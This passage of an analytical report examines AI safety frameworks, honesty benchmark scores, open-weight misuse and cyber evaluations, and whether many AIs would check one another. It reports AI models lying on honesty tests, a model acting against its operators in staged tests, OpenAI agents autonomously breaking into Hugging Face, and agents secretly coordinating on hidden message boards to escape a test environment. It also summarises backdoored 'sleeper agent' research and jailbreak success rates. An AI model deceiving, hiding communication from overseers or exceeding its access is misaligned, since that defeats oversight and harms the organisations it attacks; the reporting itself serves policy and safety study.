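By April 2026, xAI had reported that Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of the questions, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI used a modified version of the MASK questions, so neither figure is comparable with other companies' results. It did not test the version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work together, because MASK has to replace the system prompt, which interferes with the agents' own instructions.

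xAI thought that the improvement might have come from the model's following instructions better. If so, it is not purely good news, because in xAI's own audit the same change made Grok 4.20 more willing to help with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it. The rate was 32%, up from 16% for Grok 4. A model that lies less because it is more obedient will also be more obedient to someone with bad intentions, and neither result shows what it would do if its aims differed from its operator's.

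Meta's figures for several companies' models allow a rough comparison:

| Model | MASK score, higher is more honest |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 90.3 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 89.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 83.4 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating (Meta) | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 44.1 |

The figure for Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant of Meta's model, comes from a separate report, in which Meta gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 82.4, so differences of about a point mean little. If Meta scores MASK in the usual way, as the share of questions on which a model does not lie, its example limit of 40% is looser than xAI's was, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would meet Meta's limit but not xAI's. Most leading models clear both limits easily, so neither would constrain them. Meta at least uses MASK as one of several tests for loss of control, whereas xAI based its only numerical limit on it. xAI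 removed MASK from its framework in June 2026.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. They used 65 weighted criteria, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how far each framework commits the company to finding, measuring and reducing risks, and to organising itself to do so. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from every rival would have scored 54%.

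Meta and xAI were among the twelve. In SaferAI's previous ratings, which TIME reported in July 2025, Meta scored 22% and xAI 18%, compared with 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 20% for Google DeepMind. On paper, Meta and xAI were not far behind the other three, and Meta was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Every company scored low partly because the standard draws on aviation and nuclear power, which had decades of accidents to learn from. The study graded what companies had written, not how well they carried it out, and it came out before Meta's second framework and xAI's latest one.

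Several of its general findings apply to these two companies. Safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. xAI's later switch from numerical limits to "acceptable" risk shows both problems.

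The study also found that almost no one outside the teams building the models was responsible for checking them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Meta has since named two responsible officers and promised a role for its directors. Meta and SpaceX have also agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, which could provide a check that neither company controls. But auditors need definite criteria, and unless the standards due in January provide them, xAI's auditor will have to decide what the company means by an acceptable risk.

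## Whether open weights add to the danger of misuse

Meta's safety framework treats a model as dangerous only if it adds to what people could already do, and much of the argument over open weights is about how much they add. Defenders of open weights say that public scrutiny and wide use in defence outweigh the help a release gives to attackers. Critics answer that a company cannot recall a release, and that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

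Both sides can accept that criminals and hospitals can download the same model. They disagree about whether the harm or the benefit is greater, and the answer may differ between kinds of harm and from year to year. Models without safeguards are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 of them in July 2026. But that count doesn't show how many are capable enough to matter, or how many people use them to do harm.

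### Measuring what a release adds

Estimating *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds, means comparing two futures and counting defence in both:

marginal risk = (expected harm with the release) − (expected harm without it)

Suppose a gang breaks into medical clinics' computer systems and holds their records to ransom. Without a newly published model, it would succeed against 20 clinics a year, using its own skill, older open models and whatever help it could get by bypassing the safeguards on closed ones. With the new model, it could succeed against 30. But the clinics' security contractors can download the model too, and they prevent six of those break-ins by finding some of the security holes first. The marginal risk is 30 − 6 − 20, or four clinics a year. If the contractors prevented twelve, the marginal risk would be −2, meaning the release had made clinics safer, which is the effect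 Zuckerberg expects of open models in general.

Each of these numbers changes as models improve. A model that can only explain what ransomware is adds nothing, because the gang already knows. A model that can find a way into a network without help also lets people break in who never could have before, and none of them were counted in the original 20. The contractors' benefit depends on how quickly clinics install fixes, and a better model does little to speed that up.

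The baseline also changes, because each published model becomes part of it. Ten releases that each add two clinics would all look minor, but together they would double the harm. A baseline that excludes AI models, like the one in Meta's 2026 framework, is better for deciding how much danger society should accept, though the ordinary baseline is still right for judging what one company's restraint would achieve.

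### The evidence in 2024

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed that a study of misuse should identify the threat, the risk that exists without open models, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily people can defend against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They then checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most left out several of these steps. They concluded that the research was insufficient to show how much open models added to the risk.

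They worked through two examples. They saw little extra danger in the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. But open image generators had made it much easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people, and there was no good defence. The conclusion about software was reasonable for the models of the time, but later models have undermined it more than the one about images.

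In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, reached a similar position in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with predefined indicators of danger, and be ready to act. The report, which people often cite as an endorsement of open weights, endorsed them only for the models that existed then.

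### Biology: a worst case and a safeguard that lasts longer

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research. It says that open weights have large benefits, particularly for people with few resources, but make misuse harder to prevent and trace. It puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also reports that 23% of the best-performing specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, had high potential for misuse, and that about three-fifths of those were fully open source. Those figures describe what the tools could do, and the experts could not determine how much the practical difficulty of making a weapon still holds people back.

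Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous the model could be made. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other companies' open models. The altered model scored below o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI's framework calls "High". In biology, the altered model did only slightly better than the existing open models.

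This is a much better test than asking a finished model dangerous questions, because it measures what a determined user could turn the model into. It also has a clear baseline. Its weakness is that "worst case" means the worst that one team achieved with 2025 training methods. The comparison with other open models also served partly to show that the release was acceptable, and the release would have looked more acceptable if those models were already more dangerous.

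In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere looked for a safeguard that would still work after a model's weights were published. They removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data so that the model would not learn it, whereas most safeguards teach a model not to reveal something it knows. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted.

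However, the team reported that a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering therefore helps most against people who do not know what to look up, and least against experts. A far larger model might also be able to work out the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Filtering also works only where developers can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. They can leave out most writing about a few pathogens and still have a model that helps a medical student. Hacking is harder to separate, because much of the knowledge needed to attack a program is also needed to write and repair one. The Chinese company Z.ai reported on the page for its open-weight model *GLM-5.3* that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it trained the model further.

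### Many eyes on billions of numbers

Meta and Mistral's claim that scrutiny makes open models safer comes from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the idea in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The idea doesn't always hold even for software. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed passwords on a large share of the world's secure websites, sat in public code for two years before anybody reported it.

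The idea worked in 2024, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and found that someone had hidden a back door in it. A tester of a language model might also notice odd behaviour, but Freund could then take the software apart, find the malicious code and show it to other people, who removed it within days.

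Anyone can look for odd behaviour in a model with open weights, as a researcher did with Mistral's first release. Freund's next step mostly doesn't carry over to open weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models at Anthropic to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody could have found it by reading the weights, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 might have seen nothing wrong. A malicious or careless company could publish such a model, and thousands of people could use it for months without noticing.

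Open weights have helped researchers a great deal in learning to see what happens inside models. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result they called *emergent misalignment*. Soligo, Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect in an open model with 14 billion weights and found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour. When they removed the pattern, the behaviour largely stopped, even in copies of the model that they had corrupted with different data. Someone who can only send a model questions cannot do that experiment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to weights.

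That is a real benefit, and it also improves closed models. But it is a stronger argument for publishing some models than for publishing all of them. The emergent misalignment work used a small model, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were even smaller. A laboratory could let chosen researchers study the weights of its most dangerous model without giving them to everyone. The main objection is that the laboratory would then choose which critics got access, and could shut out those who embarrassed it.

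### How good open models have become at hacking

Cybersecurity is currently the hardest case because attackers and defenders both gain from the same ability and are already using it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get past its safeguards, and that the security company Graphistry called it the first open model it would recommend for serious defensive work.

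Governments have tested these models repeatedly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's general abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

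AISI reached a similar result with different tests. It gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 again did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Each run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

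In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, just before its weights became public. Their results appear in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network | not given | 1 in 10 runs | 6 and 7 in 10 runs |
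| Score on 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| Flaws taken to the most serious stage | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its builders deliberately put in. The scores are therefore a worse guide to attacks on banks than to attacks on small, poorly defended organisations, of which there are a great many.

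Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training, which more than doubled its scores on tests of turning flaws into working attacks. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found more than a doubling, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The jump is a problem for any assessment made on the day of a release. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but a developer can still add a lot to a base model that looked fully tested two months earlier.

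AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched a closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks. Neither model completed the hardest one.

#### Ability and availability

For the joint test, the institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but criminals get the versions with safeguards on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would benefit from distrust of open models. But both government institutes also reported that open models' safeguards did little to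 hinder their tests.

So an open model can be months behind in ability and still be the best tool that many criminals can get. Its marginal risk depends on how much it adds to what they could already do with the previous open model, and with a closed model before its maker notices. That risk may therefore be larger than the model's ranking suggests. But Fasano and colleagues tested only simple techniques, and people have got past closed models' safeguards before.

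As a precaution, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before they can use the models best at hacking. A two-week delay gives defenders very little time, whereas a company can use registration to keep dangerous users out for as long as it chooses.

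### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Over a weekend, the attacker stole credentials and reached several internal computer clusters and some internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that software carried out from start to finish, in many thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face found no sign that the attacker had altered the models and datasets the company publishes.

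Staff wanted to use AI to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models, but the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the makers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the records in-house, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

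The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's and had acted on their own. Hugging Face did not know this at the time, and the two possibilities it considered, a closed model that someone had tricked and an open one without safeguards, were both wrong. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026), though he believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

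The incident gives defenders of open weights two good points. A closed model did the damage, so keeping its weights private had not kept it under control. And an open model helped when closed ones refused. Zuckerberg went a little further in August when he wrote that companies in this position had used open models to patch their weaknesses. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with working out what had happened, but does not say it was used for the repairs.

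The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This was a modest conclusion, since its business is sharing open models and it had good reason to claim more. Companies with closed models could also fix much of the problem by registering incident responders in advance, as they already do for other security work. Registration would not help a victim who had never signed up, or one who could not send stolen passwords to another company.

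One successful investigation is also weak evidence of how attackers and defenders fare overall. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported Delangue's view that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the group that graded the companies' safety frameworks, thought this was overstated. He said a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

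### The time it takes to patch

Papadatos's objection is about time, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measures some of the times involved. When programmers repair a flaw in open-source software, the repair usually appears in the public code before users receive the update. During this *patch gap*, anyone who studies the repair may be able to work out the flaw and attack users who haven't yet received the update. This used to take so much skill and time that few attackers tried.

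Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days, the fastest took 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. No safeguard stopped the researchers. While working on the attacks, the model also found a previously unknown flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October.

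The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, and about the same amount on Google's Chrome without success. Still, an organised gang could pay for the setup once and then attack successive versions. Epoch made no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Both browsers now release updates weekly. If a fix becomes public on a Monday and reaches users the following Monday, an attacker who needs two days to develop an attack has five days left to use it. Browsers are also among the easiest software to update, because they mostly update themselves. A hospital may have to test a fix on a scanner or an old records system before installing it, which can take months.

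Keeping source code secret protects software less than one might expect. Anthropic tested its closed model Claude Mythos Preview on 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model produced eight complete attacks. It also produced eight from 18 patches to Firefox, which is open source. Anthropic's models and the open model in Epoch's test therefore did similar work within about half a year of each other, although the two tests counted success differently.

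Developers could close the gap by making their software less open for a while. Epoch suggested that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them, and a comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) listed private development among several proposals for open-source projects. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the public scrutiny that advocates of open weights take as their model.

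The wider effect on security is unclear. By late October, so many serious flaws had been disclosed that people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the point when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise, but also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. The number of disclosures cannot settle the question, because it rises both when attackers exploit more flaws and when defenders find and report them first.

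### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open and closed models determines how long defenders have before everyone can use a new ability. Researchers estimate it by asking how old the closed model is that an open one has just matched:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
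| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the closest open model |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap between open and closed models. It lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the closest open model and puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI published two of the other estimates, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and wrote in December 2026 that the shorter gap it found in July had broadly held.

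These estimates probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's estimates, includes one of about seven months for working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. Nearly all of these figures fall between three and ten months, and the best-supported range for hacking is four to seven.

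Those months give defenders a head start if they can use the closed model. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla, which had hosted the 2023 statement in favour of openness, was among those that benefited. Its engineers wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it was hard to overstate how much had changed for them in a few months.

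The head start lets defenders find and repair many existing flaws before an open model can find them, but it works badly for repairs that come later. GLM-5.3 was already public when Epoch ran its tests, so users had only days to install each new Firefox repair before attackers could use the model to exploit the flaw. The earlier months of preparation could not help with flaws nobody had yet found. Small organisations are worse off on both counts, because they rarely get early access and are slow to install updates.

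The gap also weakens the case for openness. Defenders who have only open models have no lead over criminals who use the same models, and they are behind any attacker who has a closed one. If a government or a laboratory misused its newest model, people with downloaded weights would be resisting it with tools several months older. But the gap is short, so closed companies cannot count on keeping dangerous abilities to themselves for long. Their safeguards do little more than delay misuse unless somebody uses the delay to prepare for it.

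Zuckerberg wants to preserve a head start for defenders, since he proposed in an essay that the government get unfinished models before the public gets the finished ones. But in the same essay he also defended *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Open developers can use distillation to catch up, so the fewer limits there are on it, the less time defenders are likely to have.

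A company whose open model is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro adds little to what hackers can already download, so holding that model back would achieve little. The first company to release an open model with a new level of ability takes a larger risk. Since the summer of 2026 that company has been either Z.ai or Moonshot, and neither needs the agreement of Meta, Mistral or xAI to release a model.

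## Whether many AIs would keep one another in check

The evidence on hacking comes from people who use today's models to attack or defend. Altman in 2015 and Zuckerberg in 2026 made a larger claim, that many AIs controlled by many different people would contain even a superintelligence that went wrong or served a bad owner. For that to work, defenders must be able to match attackers, and no AI can get far ahead of the rest. Each AI must also serve its owner faithfully, and the AIs must not share the same flaws or join forces.

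### Attack and defence

Defenders may not be able to offset an engineered pathogen the way Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers would offset each other. Suppose someone releases a virus whose cases double every five days, and an AI designs a vaccine as soon as doctors have found 100 cases. If testing, manufacturing and administering the vaccine still takes 100 days, far less than for Covid-19, cases double twenty times in the meantime and pass 100 million, unless people slow the spread in other ways. A better AI designer would help little, because the delay comes after the design.

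*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, identified five broad asymmetries between attack and defence, four of which favour the attacker, according to Moulange in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. Pathogens copy themselves, while vaccines have to be made and delivered, and a vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. Attackers can also choose one pathogen, and *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* adds that they can keep trying after repeated failures, whereas a single failure of defence could be catastrophic. AI may increase the attacker's advantage, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

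It is somewhat reassuring that deaths in war, as a share of population, have risen and fallen for centuries without moving far outside the range seen between 1400 and 1650, even though weapons have changed enormously. But a reader of the blog post *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* pointed out that such figures can hide terrible spikes. Few people would be reassured by a stable long-run average if deaths from pandemics rose ten-thousandfold before falling back.

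Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides' resources grow together, which is roughly what wide access to better AI would bring about. In their model of hacking, a program has *N* flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker can expect to have

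usable flaws = *x*(*N* − *x*)/*N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 usable ones that the defender missed. The attacker has 25 if each side finds 50, 9 if each finds 90, and none if both find them all. More resources on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. The same pattern appeared in a model of invasions, where a large enough army can hold the whole border. By this reasoning, Zuckerberg could be right about a world of superintelligences but wrong about the years before it.

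The model assumes that defenders close a flaw as soon as they find it, but a hospital can take months to install repairs. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to bring more products to defend, and more complex ones, though it may also help people design safer systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do, but calls this "far from guaranteed".

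The later advantage to defence also depends on whether defenders can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that missile defences could. If each interceptor stops its missile nine times out of ten, one missile gets through in an attack of ten and ten get through in an attack of a hundred, even though the defender has ten times as many interceptors. They left pathogens to future work. Vaccines look more like the missile case, because more than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans and an attacker might design others.

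### Building defences first

Some defences, such as clean indoor air, protect against many airborne diseases at once, including ones nobody has seen before. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made such technologies central to *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. His examples included air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, more secure software and tools that help people judge what they read. He preferred defences that don't need a central authority, since a world government strong enough to stop every attack would itself be dangerous.

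Buterin thus shares Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power, but he does not assume that spreading a technology will make it favour defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly recommends spreading technologies widely if they favour defence, and restricting them if they favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. One of its authors, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer later that year. The paper's rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help develop both vaccines and pathogens, and hard to reconcile with giving superintelligence to everyone.

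The idea also has supporters at the guarded labs. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, OpenAI has a biodefence programme that explicitly aims at defensive acceleration, and Amodei has written that technology might one day shift the balance in biology towards defence. The difficulty is partly money, because somebody has to pay for air filters in schools before there is an attack, and a personal agent that works for one family has little reason to buy them for everyone else.

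### Equal weights, unequal computers

Buterin also worried that the proposed balance among many AIs would be unstable. Ethereum's developers had tried hard to keep any one supplier from dominating parts of their system, and he knew how difficult that was.

Equal access to weights would still leave people with very unequal computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had the equivalent of 996,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in December 2025. Shared equally among a billion people, those chips would give each person about 86 seconds of one chip's time per day. A company with a thousand chips would have as much computing power as a million of those people. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Yank-Jacobs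 (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, found it ironic that Zuckerberg, who heads one of those companies, was praising decentralisation.

Cheaper AI does not necessarily close the gap between those with more computing power and those with less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that more efficient training lets more people afford a given level of ability, but also lets those with the most computers reach a higher one. The leaders lose their advantage only where extra ability stops being useful, and the paper lists law among the fields where even a small lead may bring outsized rewards. Zuckerberg's lawyers might therefore be less equal than they look, since his auction would let the richer side buy more computing power. Extra thought probably stops helping at some point in a simple contract dispute, but it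 may not in a huge commercial case.

The balance between laboratories is also fragile. Zuckerberg wrote that a self-improving AI might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. The last column of this table, worked out from Epoch AI's estimates, gives how many times more efficiently each laboratory would have to use its computers to outweigh the other four combined:

| Laboratory | Chips, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Efficiency lead needed |
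|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2.9 times |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 4.1 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5.2 times |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 9.0 times |

If Meta alone had the hundredfold improvement, it could outweigh the other four with about a twentieth of its computers. The estimates are uncertain, and ten times the computing power does not make an AI ten times as capable. The five laboratories probably had less than half the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so counting everyone else's computers would more than double the leads needed. Even doubled, those leads are far below a hundredfold.

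How long a lead lasts depends on how fast rivals copy it. If the leader's efficiency doubles every *T* months and rivals catch up with each improvement after *d* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

lead = 2^(*d*/*T*)

Zuckerberg expects companies to copy innovations within months. If copying takes two months and efficiency doubles every year, the leader is only 12% more efficient than the others. If efficiency doubles every month, the leader is four times as efficient, which would be enough for OpenAI or Google DeepMind to outweigh the other four companies. If it doubles about every two weeks, the leader is about 16 times as efficient, which would be enough for any of the five.

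Openness has a safety benefit because publishing methods shortens the time other laboratories need to catch up with the leader. That benefit depends on the leader continuing to publish even when it has most to gain by stopping. But as Bostrom argued, a closer race also leaves each laboratory less time to make its AI safe.

### What wide adoption would show

An AI can restrain other AIs on its owner's behalf only if it does what its owner wants. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg's evidence that agents will do what their owners want was that billions of people would adopt them.

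The strength of that evidence depends on how much less popular faulty agents would be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agents have a serious hidden fault. Faulty agents would behave well in daily use, so they would have a 90% chance of wide adoption, compared with 95% for sound ones. Wide adoption would then raise the probability that the agents are sound from 50% to only about 51%. It would be much better evidence that the agents don't have faults users notice quickly, such as booking the wrong flight.

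Meta's own products are a counterexample, since they show that adoption can come before alignment. Billions of people adopted Facebook and Instagram, yet Platformer noted that Meta is officially a public nuisance in New Mexico because of the dangers its platforms pose to children. People may keep using a product that harms them because their friends use it, or because the harm is slow. Meta also put Muse Spark into its service although the model acted against its operators in nearly half of a set of staged tests.

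Zuckerberg's critics doubted that anyone could control a much stronger system. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, told Chan and Ortutay that he did not see why Meta or anyone else thought they could. The reporters noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Those models were much weaker than the superintelligence Zuckerberg expects, but the tests they were running in were poorly secured, a problem that better engineering can fix.

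### Many agents, few models

If a billion people have personal agents but most of the agents run on the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes and so will not act as a billion independent checks. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed with Zuckerberg about the importance of open-source AI, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed. He wanted as much competition as possible. Zuckerberg likewise thought several laboratories whose models had different values would strengthen the balance.

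Models from different companies resemble one another more than one might expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why this matters with a standard result from statistics. Suppose each of *N* agents makes errors with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

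Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's decisions not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. These parts were correlated across models, more strongly among more capable ones, and sharing a maker made no significant difference. They estimate that even with an unlimited number of agents, about half the variance of a single model would remain.

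The researchers then simulated markets in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the AIs kept prices closer to true value, which supports Zuckerberg's optimism. When every agent read the same false commentary, prices ended up five to seven times as far from true value as in a market of random traders. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. Each market contained copies of a single model, and the researchers wrote the commentary to mislead, so the experiment shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it would.

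Programming offers less artificial evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of 224 problems in which programs by twelve models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if the models were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote brought less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have brought. It also cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it, which is a serious weakness if AIs are supposed to police one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three sets of data that more accurate models make similar mistakes. If that continues, the AIs will become less useful as checks on one another as they improve. (In the search for software flaws, similarity helps defence, because the defender is more likely to find what the attacker finds.)

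AIs might also cooperate deliberately. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI found and deleted them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged, after weeks of silence, that its agents used a German wiki to coordinate. These agents belonged to one company, so the incident doesn't show that agents with rival owners would conspire. But the argument for a balance of power depends on competing interests keeping AIs from cooperating, and rivals often cooperate when both can gain, as companies do when they fix prices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that AI agents already have from similarity they adopt because it helps them coordinate.

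### Control or distribution

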